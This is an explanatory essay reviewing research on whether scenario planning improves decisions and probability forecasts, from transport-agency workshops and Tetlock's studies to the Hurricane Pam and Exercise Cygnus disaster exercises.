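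The best evidence about experienced people comes from three workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran for American transport agencies. The participants included heads of freight companies, transport executives, government planners and military staff. Each agency chose real investments for them to judge, such as highways, railway lines and ports, and told them it would use their opinions in planning for the next thirty years.

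A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three or four ready-made scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in each group. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. The experts voted with poker chips, dividing 100 points among the investments and vetoing one to three as wasteful. They answered the original questions again before lunch. In the afternoon, the groups explained their votes to one another, discussed which investments were useful in most of the scenarios, and answered the questions a third time.

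At the first workshop, held at a state transport department, the experts changed 189 of 343 judgements between the first and last questionnaires, but the number they called "highly certain" fell only from 158 to 157. At the second, held at an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is an even chance and 1 is certainty.

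These figures are evidence against the idea that scenarios generally cure overconfidence. They don't show whether the experts' confidence became better matched to the merits of each project. If the experts grew surer about the good projects and less sure about the bad ones, their average confidence would stay the same while their judgement improved. Nobody could check this at the time, because the investments were meant to serve the region for decades.

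After working with a single scenario, people tended to think better of investments that were useful in it and worse of those that were wasteful. At the port, the experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had voted useful in its scenario, and 39 of these changes (63%) favoured the investment. They changed 70 judgements about investments that the group had voted wasteful, and 48 of these changes (69%) went against the investment. Among all the changed judgements, 47% were favourable. The experts were assigned to scenarios at random, which strengthens this result, but the same experts cast the votes and filled in the questionnaires. Someone who had come to like a railway line for an unrelated reason would probably have favoured it both times. Even so, a planner who shows the board only *Full House* is likely to win some votes for the terminal.

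Experts were less willing to change judgements they held firmly. At the state department, they changed 36% of the judgements they had been highly certain about and about 73% of the others. The port workshop produced a similar gap. This is discouraging, since the people with the firmest opinions may most need to reconsider them. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because an expert who is already certain cannot become more certain.

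The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. At a federal agency, 27 experts recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. They did this before and after the scenario work, making 351 recommendations each time.

| Recommended strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, the least flexible: carry out specific projects | 229 | 176 |
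| Option 2 | 53 | 54 |
| Option 3 | 43 | 81 |
| Option 4, the most flexible: allocate money to that kind of infrastructure | 26 | 40 |

Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and most of the lost support went to Option 3. Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons why half the recommendations still favoured specific projects. The experts may have wanted to start building whatever the future held, because American roads and bridges were in such poor condition, or scenarios may have only limited power to make people prefer flexibility.

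The main weakness of all three workshops is the lack of a control group, which the agencies left out because they wanted every expert's opinion on the scenarios. Some answers would have changed even if the experts had spent the day discussing the same projects without scenarios, or had just been asked again a few days later. On the port's seven-point scale, even a move from "almost totally certain" to "very likely" counted as a change.

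The result on flexibility has further problems. The organisers pointed out in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and the afternoon discussion was about investments that suit several futures, so the experts could easily have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for. The 351 recommendations also came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent answers would be. An agency could deal with most of these problems by inviting twice as many experts and giving half of them an ordinary forecast instead of scenarios.

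### Experiments with a comparison group

Several other experiments did compare people who used scenarios with people who did not. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group. They measured framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a board may prefer a plan that "keeps 600 of 1,000 dock jobs" to one that "cuts 400". Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality themselves. The framing result is more convincing, because wishful thinking is less likely to produce consistent choices than a good opinion of one's own decision.

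Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of options, but one version presented scenarios and the other forecasts. The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

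This is one of the more useful experiments because it compares scenarios with the method they are supposed to improve on and measures what people chose. It is less clear which part of the scenarios made the difference. According to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecast version gave best-estimate probabilities and the other gave alternative scenarios. People may have looked harder at the worst futures because they had scenarios, or because they had no probabilities to reassure them that those futures were unlikely.

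Scenarios may also help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had participants play several rounds of a business game in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if players had done very well with the old strategy.

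This fits other research on success. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a study by Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), who first found in company archives that successful firms kept their strategies after their industries had changed radically. They then ran an experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one was told that the organisation had performed well in the past and the other that it had performed badly. Past success made people slower to see that they needed to change. If scenarios have the least effect on people who have been successful, they will be weakest among managers whose forecasts had usually been right, the group Pierre Wack most wanted them to influence.

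The results for engineers are much weaker. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, studied 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students. Each participant had ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, trading off financial against environmental results, and then rated how they had made the decision. In a second round with new concepts, 28 participants also received two future scenarios for each product, while the other 19 received only the usual report.

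The group with scenarios did relatively better on six of seven aspects of decision-making, such as considering uncertainty, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. On some aspects the scenario group had not improved, and came out ahead only because the other group's ratings fell. The strongest results were for understanding the context of the decision and for using qualitative criteria, each with a *p*-value of about 0.06, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if scenarios had no effect. The questionnaire had 16 items, so chance alone would produce about one result that strong. Parolin and colleagues treat their findings as initial evidence in favour of scenarios, which seems generous.

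The scenario group also considered alternatives slightly less than the other participants did, plausibly because they had more to read in the same ten minutes, but this difference was not significant either. A board that receives four long scenarios an hour before a vote might also give less thought to alternatives.

Parolin and colleagues also summarise an earlier comparison, by Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), of how people in four companies made decisions. Those who took part in scenario planning became less spontaneous, more intuitive and more dependent on other people. It is unclear whether these changes are improvements. Relying on colleagues, for example, is useful if they know something relevant, but it can also delay a decision or spread a mistake.

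### Is a different decision a better one?

Most of these experiments cannot show that scenarios improve decisions, because they included no independent test of whether a decision was good. A preference for flexibility does not show that a decision improved, since flexibility usually costs money. In the earlier example, building the port's terminal in stages cost an extra £40 million and saved £300 million if the largest customer left. On average, staging saves money only if the chance of losing that customer is above 40/300, or about 13%. If the real chance is 5%, a workshop that persuades the board to build in stages has made the board's decision worse, unless the port could not survive the larger loss.

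Choosing robust strategies raises the same difficulty. Someone who pays more attention to the worst futures may be correcting a habit of ignoring them, or may be giving them too much weight. The fishery experiment shows that scenarios can shift people's attention, but the right amount of attention depends on how likely the worst futures are and how much damage they would do. If a fishery could never recover from a collapse, a cautious manager would be right to give up some of the catch to avoid one.

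Decisions in the business game are easier to judge, because players who switched to the new strategy did better. But the researchers designed the game so that switching was the right move. Real companies sometimes do well by waiting out a bad year, and a manager who abandons a sound strategy at the first sign of trouble can do as much harm as one who never changes. A fuller test would include some games in which the old strategy recovers. This would help show whether working with scenarios had improved players' judgement, so that they switched only when they should, or had just made them restless, so that they switched every time.

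Researchers also know little about how long the effects last. Most of the experiments took place in a single session, and the transport experts gave their final answers at the end of the workshop. A real board may vote months later, after a budget round. Phadnis and colleagues make the same point about duration, and add that companies such as Shell, which use scenarios continually, might see different effects. They also note that their experts would not have to answer for their recommendations. Executives who will be blamed for an empty terminal may be more cautious, or more determined to defend what they have already said.

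Another gap is that participants in several of these experiments read scenarios someone else had written. Many supporters believe people learn most from building the scenarios, because they have to argue about what causes what. Parolin and colleagues suggest that reading alone brings some of the benefits, but their results are too weak to show it. If building matters most, these experiments may underestimate what scenario planning can do.

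### Can a laboratory test scenario planning?

People have long doubted that laboratory experiments can show how real organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who argued in 1977 that simplifying an organisation's surroundings removes the things that determine how it responds. A student who spends an hour on an imaginary port has no rival in the next office, no loan to repay and no reputation to protect. If scenarios work by getting departments to talk to each other over several months, an experiment on individuals will miss the effect.

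Derbyshire and colleagues defend testing the parts of scenario planning separately by comparing it to treating an illness with both biological and social causes. Doctors can test a drug and social support separately, then test whether patients who receive both recover more often than those who receive only one. The separate tests are still useful even if the combined treatment does more than the sum of its parts. The researchers also recommend using case studies alongside experiments, as Audia and colleagues did with archives, because a case study can trace how a change came about and an experiment can test one suspected cause of it.

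Their reply answers the claim that experiments are useless, but it does not make the existing ones realistic, and they criticise several themselves. Schoemaker asked his MBA students about matters such as the number of medals at a forthcoming Olympics, which had little to do with anything they would manage. Meissner and Wulf assigned people to groups at random, which makes the comparison between the groups fair but does not make students resemble executives. To generalise to executives, researchers would also need to draw their participants at random from the people who do scenario planning. Derbyshire and colleagues believe that no experiment on scenario planning has used both random assignment and random sampling.

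Doing both inside one company would be difficult because few executives are responsible for strategy, and they talk to each other. If half of the port's directors worked through *Passed By*, the other half would hear about it within a day.

Mintzberg's objection also applies to favourable results. Supporters who dismiss a negative experiment because it used students in a laboratory cannot rely on the business game or the framing study, which have the same weakness. The transport workshops come closest to real scenario planning, but they had no control group.

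Salo (2023), in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, points out that experiments comparing even a few features of scenario exercises can require hundreds of participants. Suppose researchers want to know whether it matters if there are few or many scenarios, if uncertainties are described in words or numbers, if the participants are students or managers, and if they already know each other. These four choices make 16 combinations. With groups of five, testing each combination once would take 80 people, and testing each one ten times would take 800. Nobody could take part twice, because the first exercise would influence the second.

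Salo concludes that experiments are better at finding general patterns than at predicting what a particular method will do for a particular organisation. He also thinks the value of scenarios depends on how turbulent an organisation's surroundings are. In a stable industry, an elaborate scenario process might change how managers think and still waste their time. He nevertheless wants more experiments, because even modest findings could help planners design better workshops.

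Derbyshire and colleagues think online experiments can quickly test particular steps, such as the wording of an instruction, but not the discussions that real workshops depend on. To test the whole process, they would run an experiment during a real company's scenario exercise and then repeat it in several other companies. They would expect an important effect to show up in many of the companies, even if the results varied. They think a research council would be willing to pay for these experiments.

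## Does imagining more futures make probability estimates better or worse?

Imagining more futures tends to make probability estimates worse, unless people also check that their numbers are consistent. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to judge detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. But in a later forecasting tournament, people briefly trained in scenarios forecast slightly better than people without that training. The training also covered rules of probability, which may explain the different result, but nobody has tested this directly.

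### Tetlock's experiments with political experts

Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the experts were overconfident, and he wanted to know whether scenario exercises would help. One exercise, from around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, was about whether Canada would break up, and another was about the Japanese economy.

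The experts began with the simple question about Canada, and their probabilities added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the question into many specific outcomes, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities now added up to 158% on average. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the total should still have been 100%, whatever Canada's prospects were. Someone who trusted those figures would be willing to pay £1.58 for a set of bets, one on each outcome, that would return exactly £1.

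The most open-minded experts did worst. Tetlock called them foxes, a term borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, while hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, partly because they learned more from their mistakes. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But in the Canadian exercise the foxes' probabilities added up to 209%. They seem to have changed their minds in response to each new story, even though the stories were invented and gave them no new evidence.

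In his 2006 Econlib review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Bryan Caplan notes that imagining scenarios inflated probability estimates most among foxes who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odder stories, which protected them. LeCompte adds in a review of the book that scenarios of change inflated probabilities more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. Specialists may be especially vulnerable because they know enough to fill in the missing steps of almost any story.

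Caplan also reports that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the impossible totals, because it comes from only two topics. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. If they had won, the experts who thought a break-up was likely would have looked perceptive.

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock warns that scenarios can make people give "too much probability to too many possibilities", but he recommends them for thinking about the past. People who know how something turned out tend to forget how unsure they were beforehand, and imagining other outcomes can remind them. In the book, according to LeCompte, exercises that took experts back to the conditions of the time partly corrected their memories of their own forecasts. But when experts imagined alternative histories,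 their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

### Why do the probabilities add up to too much?

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. In *Support Theory* (1994), they argue that people judge descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how someone describes it. On their theory, people compare the support for a possibility, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, with the support for the alternative:

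judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

Unpacking, which means splitting a general possibility into specific versions, tends to raise its judged probability because people do not think of all the versions on their own. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others estimated that 18% were from cancer, 22% from heart attacks and 33% from other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

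The port's four futures show how this can push a total above 100%. Suppose the evidence for each is equally strong, so each deserves a support of 1. A director judging *Full House* should compare its support of 1 with a combined support of 3 for the others, which gives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. But a director who thinks of the others vaguely as "everything else" may give them a combined support of only 2. *Full House* then gets 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. If the director judges all four futures this way, the total is about 133%.

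More scenarios make the problem worse. With eight equally supported futures, the alternatives to any one of them should together get seven times its support. If they again get only two-thirds of that, each future gets a probability of about 18% instead of 12.5%, and the total is 141%. As long as the alternatives get two-thirds of their proper support, the total stays below 150% however many futures the director adds. By the same arithmetic, the foxes' 209% would mean that they gave the alternatives less than half of the proper support.

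The theory predicts no inflation when there are only two specific outcomes, because neither is part of a vague category. It also predicts that breaking an outcome's alternative into specific cases lowers the outcome's estimated probability. A planner who writes four detailed stories about the terminal failing and only one line about it succeeding can make failure seem more likely without any new evidence, and four detailed stories of success would have the opposite effect.

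The same error appears in medicine. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which people judged how likely various diagnoses were for three imaginary patients. Their estimates for each patient added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the list of diagnoses split "other" into specific ones. It made no difference whether people answered with numbers, words or both.

People's probability estimates may add up to more than 100% even if they don't neglect the alternatives. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes this error to random mistakes in memory. Suppose a director estimates probabilities by recalling similar cases, but misremembers one case in ten. If there are four equally likely outcomes, the director will correctly count nine-tenths of the 25% of cases that match a given outcome, and wrongly count a tenth of the 75% that don't. The estimate for each outcome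 will be 30% (22.5% + 7.5%), and the four estimates will total 120%. With eight equally likely outcomes, the total is 160%. With two, the mistakes cancel out and the total is 100%.

Unpacking doesn't always raise probability estimates. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or other diseases to be less likely than death from disease. Support theory cannot explain this. A likely reason is that the unusual causes of death made the whole category seem unusual. If so, a scenario exercise that gives a convincing account of how the port loses its largest customer may make the loss seem more likely, while a far-fetched account may make it seem less likely.

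### Why does a detailed story seem more likely?

Scenarios split up the future and add detail to each part. Each added event should make a story less probable, because it is another thing that has to happen. Suppose *Passed By* depends on five steps: trade keeps growing, the rival harbour gets permission to dredge, it finishes the channel on time, the two largest shipping lines move there, and the smaller lines follow. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance. A reader who finds every step convincing may still feel about 80% sure of the story.

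Some people even think the detailed version is more likely than the general one, which is the conjunction fallacy that Schoemaker blamed for his students' wider ranges. Tetlock gives the example of a flood somewhere in North America that kills at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. Many people think such a flood is more likely if they are told that an earthquake causes it by breaking a dam. But the general version already includes floods caused that way, so the detailed version can't be more likely. Tetlock thinks people make this mistake because they replace a hard question, whether the forecast is accurate, with an easier one, whether the story is interesting.

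Detail can also help people think of examples. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for "-ing" words, which are easier to think of, even though every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter. Similarly, a director may find it easier to picture a rival dredging a deeper channel than to list every reason a customer might leave.

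Earlier experiments found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did.

How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. But imagining symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made the disease seem less likely. Scenario writers try to make their stories easy to picture, so they are more likely to raise readers' probability estimates than to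 lower them.

### Does scenario training improve forecasts?

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a tournament in which Tetlock took part. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* how their team competed against four other university groups to forecast world events. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, sponsored the contest. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

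In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each type of training took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to overpredict change, write incoherent scenarios or give a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a fuller description, in which people also learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and use the best and worst cases to set a sensible range.

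Probability training put more emphasis on reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. Someone forecasting whether the port will lose its largest customer would first ask how often similar ports have lost theirs. The training also taught people to average estimates from several sources, such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). For each possible outcome, they subtracted the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability and squared the difference, then added up the squares. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. A 50% forecast always scores 0.5, so a confident forecast can score much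 better or much worse than that.

Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. Both differences were statistically significant, although the gap between the two kinds of training was less clear-cut (*p* = 0.026). The average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month show that the benefit of scenario training was small and uneven:

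| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| First week, in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks, working alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Middle two weeks, in teams | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Last week, working alone | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Last week, in teams | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

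Scenario training helped most in the first week of a question. By the middle it made almost no difference, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Thinking of more possibilities may be most useful when there is little news to go on. But the averages for particular weeks and groups are less reliable than the overall result, so this pattern could be partly due to chance.

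Kokotajlo calculates that a forecaster who is always 80% sure, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32. By the same method, the improvement from 0.44 to 0.41 is like going from being right 67% of the time to 71%, with confidence matching accuracy in both cases. This is a useful gain from 45 minutes of training, but by the last week the gain from working in a team was much larger.

The training also improved calibration. Every group was overconfident, the untrained group most of all. Forecasts of 100% were the least reliable. Those made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, often because people did not update them.

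The training may have helped just by making people try harder, since the untrained group did not spend 45 minutes on another task. Mellers and colleagues checked whether trained people did better only because they forecast later or updated more often, and concluded that the training had a separate benefit. This makes extra effort a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because trained people could also have thought harder about each forecast.

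The researchers did not test scenario training separately again. In the second year they kept only probability training, which had been more successful, and later they combined the two. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, over four yearly tournaments, training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. A 10% improvement would reduce a score of 0.40 to 0.36. These results show that short training can improve forecasts, but they don't show how much the scenarios contributed.

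Kokotajlo reports that forecasters in the later training noted which of its principles they had used, and that only the use of reference classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. This doesn't prove that reference classes improved the forecasts, because people may use them most on questions that have obvious precedents and are therefore easier.

### Why did the tournament give a different result?

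The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Tetlock's experts judged many detailed branches of one question, and nothing kept their probabilities from growing. The tournament volunteers also learned to imagine more futures, but the same lesson warned them against the two mistakes that Tetlock's exercises encouraged: letting probabilities add up to more than 100% and expecting too much change.

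The form of the questions may also have protected the volunteers from inflating their estimates. Most questions had only two possible answers, so giving one a 60% chance automatically gave the other 40%. Support theory predicts little or no inflation in such cases. The tournament therefore shows that scenario training can make forecasts more accurate, but not that it would have kept the foxes' total at 100%.

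Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by randomly dividing experts into three groups and giving them the same questions, each with five or six possible outcomes. The first group would just estimate the probabilities, the second would write scenarios before estimating, and the third would write scenarios, estimate, and then check its probabilities for consistency. If the consistency check is what matters, the second group should do worse than the first, and the third should do at least as well as the first.

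Tournament questions also had much shorter horizons than most scenario planning. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, whereas the port's board wants to know about 2041. Kokotajlo notes that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Reference classes may be less useful and imagination more useful over such periods, but the tournament offers no evidence either way.

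A good forecasting method can still miss an event. Forecasters in the tournament were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a confrontation. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

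Someone who had written scenarios about fishing disputes might have kept a higher probability, but they would also have had to assign higher probabilities to many other confrontations that never happened. A forecast of 20% scores 1.28 when the event occurs, even if 20% was the right estimate, so a bad score on one question does not show that the method was wrong.

### Can people correct the total afterwards?

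The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. Suppose the port's directors start by giving *Full House* 35%, *Passed By* 25%, *Slow Tide* 25% and *Empty Quay* 15%. After a day of storytelling, they raise these to 48%, 48%, 32% and 32%, which add up to 160%. Dividing each by 1.6 gives 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The total is now 100%, but *Passed By* and *Empty Quay* have each gained five points, although the directors learned nothing new about trade or the rival harbour.

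Rescaling did not restore the accuracy of Tetlock's foxes either. Collins reports that after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs who saw their mistake tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, so the stories still influenced their corrected estimates.

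Rescaling can also leave unlikely futures with too much probability. In the example of faulty memory, suppose one outcome really has a 70% chance and three others have 10% each. Misremembering one case in ten produces estimates of 66% for the likely outcome and 18% for each of the others, which add up to 120%. Rescaling lowers these to 55% and 15%.

Directors should sometimes change their estimates after a scenario exercise. For example, they might learn that the rival harbour already has permission to dredge, which is a good reason to raise the probability of *Passed By*. They then have to lower the probabilities of other futures by the same total. Before raising a probability, they could write down which new fact justifies the change and which other future has become less likely.

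Planners who refuse to use probabilities, as Shell's did, still have this problem, but it is harder to see. In the earlier example, building the terminal in stages saved money on average only if the port had more than about a 13% chance of losing its largest customer. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and vivid stories inflate the board's sense of it by as much as they inflated the average expert's estimate on Canada. The board will then act as if the chance were 16% and build in stages, even though that plan costs more on average.

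A complete list of outcomes makes the error easier to spot. Kokotajlo was once estimating on Metaculus, a forecasting website, how likely each of several causes was to make humanity extinct. He realised that his answers were going to add up to more than 100% and lowered them all. He says that if he had considered only the first few causes, he would have thought them much more likely than he had reason to.

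Keeping the total in mind while judging the parts also helps. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* describes experiments on the opposite mistake, in which people thought an outcome less likely when they saw its probability split into parts than when they saw a single figure. In one experiment, people who mentioned the total when explaining their answers did not make this mistake. The port's directors could first agree on the chance that demand will be high, then divide that figure between *Full House* and *Passed By*.

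## Did disaster exercises prepare governments for the disasters that followed?

In the best-known cases, disaster exercises mostly failed to prepare governments. Exercises in the United States and Britain exposed serious weaknesses before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19, but governments had corrected few of them by the time those disasters struck. South Korea did better. Its specialists practised identifying an unknown pneumonia in December 2019 and used the same methods on COVID-19 a month later.

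A government can be unprepared because nobody considered a danger, because people knew about a weakness and left it alone, or because it didn't apply a lesson from one emergency to a slightly different one. Imagining more futures can reveal dangers nobody had considered, and may help people apply lessons more widely. It doesn't help a government that already knows about many weaknesses it hasn't fixed.

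### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency planners had long feared that a hurricane would flood New Orleans, and in 1999 they proposed an exercise to prepare for one. It did not take place until July 2004. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the exercise was repeatedly delayed and that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, then cut the budget, forcing the organisers to do less.

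The Hurricane Pam exercise brought 270 experts to Baton Rouge for eight days and cost about $1 million, the Sun Journal (2005) reported. The invented storm was a slow category 3 hurricane that left 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. According to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the organisers made it slow because a slower hurricane pushes more seawater ashore, and drowning has historically caused nine in ten storm deaths.

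Pam confirmed that state and local agencies could not cope with such a storm without federal help. But the participants were still developing a plan rather than rehearsing a finished one. The director of FEMA, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans, who would have to help lead the response, did not take part.

Katrina struck thirteen months later, in August 2005. According to the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, government analysts warned beforehand that the levees might break or overflow, and FEMA staff wrote in internal slides that the damage could be worse than in the Pam exercise. The exercise had given officials something to compare the storm with, but they still lacked a working plan. In January 2006 the committee held a hearing on why the exercise had not left them better prepared.

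Officials had imagined almost exactly what happened, so this was mainly a failure to act. Katrina moved faster than Pam, the invented storm, so Pam was the harder test in that respect. A government that had fully prepared for Pam would probably have coped much better with Katrina. Officials had only thirteen months to prepare. Holding the exercise soon after 1999 would have given them several more years, though Britain's experience suggests they might not have used the time.

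### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

Britain held its main pandemic exercise more than three years before COVID-19. The fullest account is *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the country's public inquiry into the pandemic.

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons. It began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

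The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from the exercise. The health service, social care and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough, and organisations had planned without consulting one another. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need support of its own. Overall, the organisers concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

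In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with these problems, and expected it to finish by early 2018. Instead, the board stopped meeting for a year from November 2018 while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during the real pandemic, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons.

The work officials did finish was useful. They had made some progress on managing large numbers of deaths and had drafted an influenza bill. According to the UK government (2026), that draft became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although it lacked some of the powers ministers turned out to need. Without Cygnus, the government might have had to write its emergency law from scratch.

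Ministers defended the decision to prepare for a no-deal exit first. One of them, Oliver Dowden, told the inquiry that this work had made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could be moved to the pandemic response. The preparations also increased stocks of critical medicines. This is a fair point, since planning for one emergency can help with another. But Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline even without the no-deal work. In August 2017, well before that work took over, a senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough people.

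The number of lessons completed is only a rough measure of how prepared a government is. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 when COVID-19 arrived, while the UK as a whole had completed 8 by June 2020. But Scotland's unfinished work included expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted, which mattered far more than some of the paperwork. Social care was also a recurring weakness elsewhere in Britain. *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* (Ford, 2026) reports the inquiry's later finding that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care.

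An exercise can even make leaders less careful. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him, because they suggested that everything was in hand. The appearance of a decision left him calm rather than worried, even though much of the work had stalled.

### Why was planning for influenza not enough?

Even if Britain had acted on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, it would still have lacked a system for testing and tracing millions of people. The exercise started in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when the disease had already spread widely, so participants didn't have to practise stopping it.

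Britain had separate plans for dangerous new infections, but these assumed small outbreaks. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The simulated outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 other people who might have caught the disease from them. Officials at Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases of such a disease as "large scale". The health service's new units for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

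COVID-19 fit neither set of plans, because it was a new coronavirus that spread like pandemic influenza. Several of the 12 actions recommended after Exercise Alice were relevant to COVID-19, including developing a test that laboratories could scale up, comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation, and writing a briefing on South Korea's MERS outbreak. Nobody was made responsible for these actions, and officials never completed the briefing or the work on quarantine. Hallett found that no one in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

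Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The disease was different, but the problem was more than bad luck, because many needs are the same in any severe respiratory pandemic, including protective equipment, hospital staff and support for care homes. The scale of deaths in the Cygnus scenario was also about right, since COVID-19 killed over 200,000 people in Britain, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026). The influenza plans were too narrow, and the government had not carried them out.

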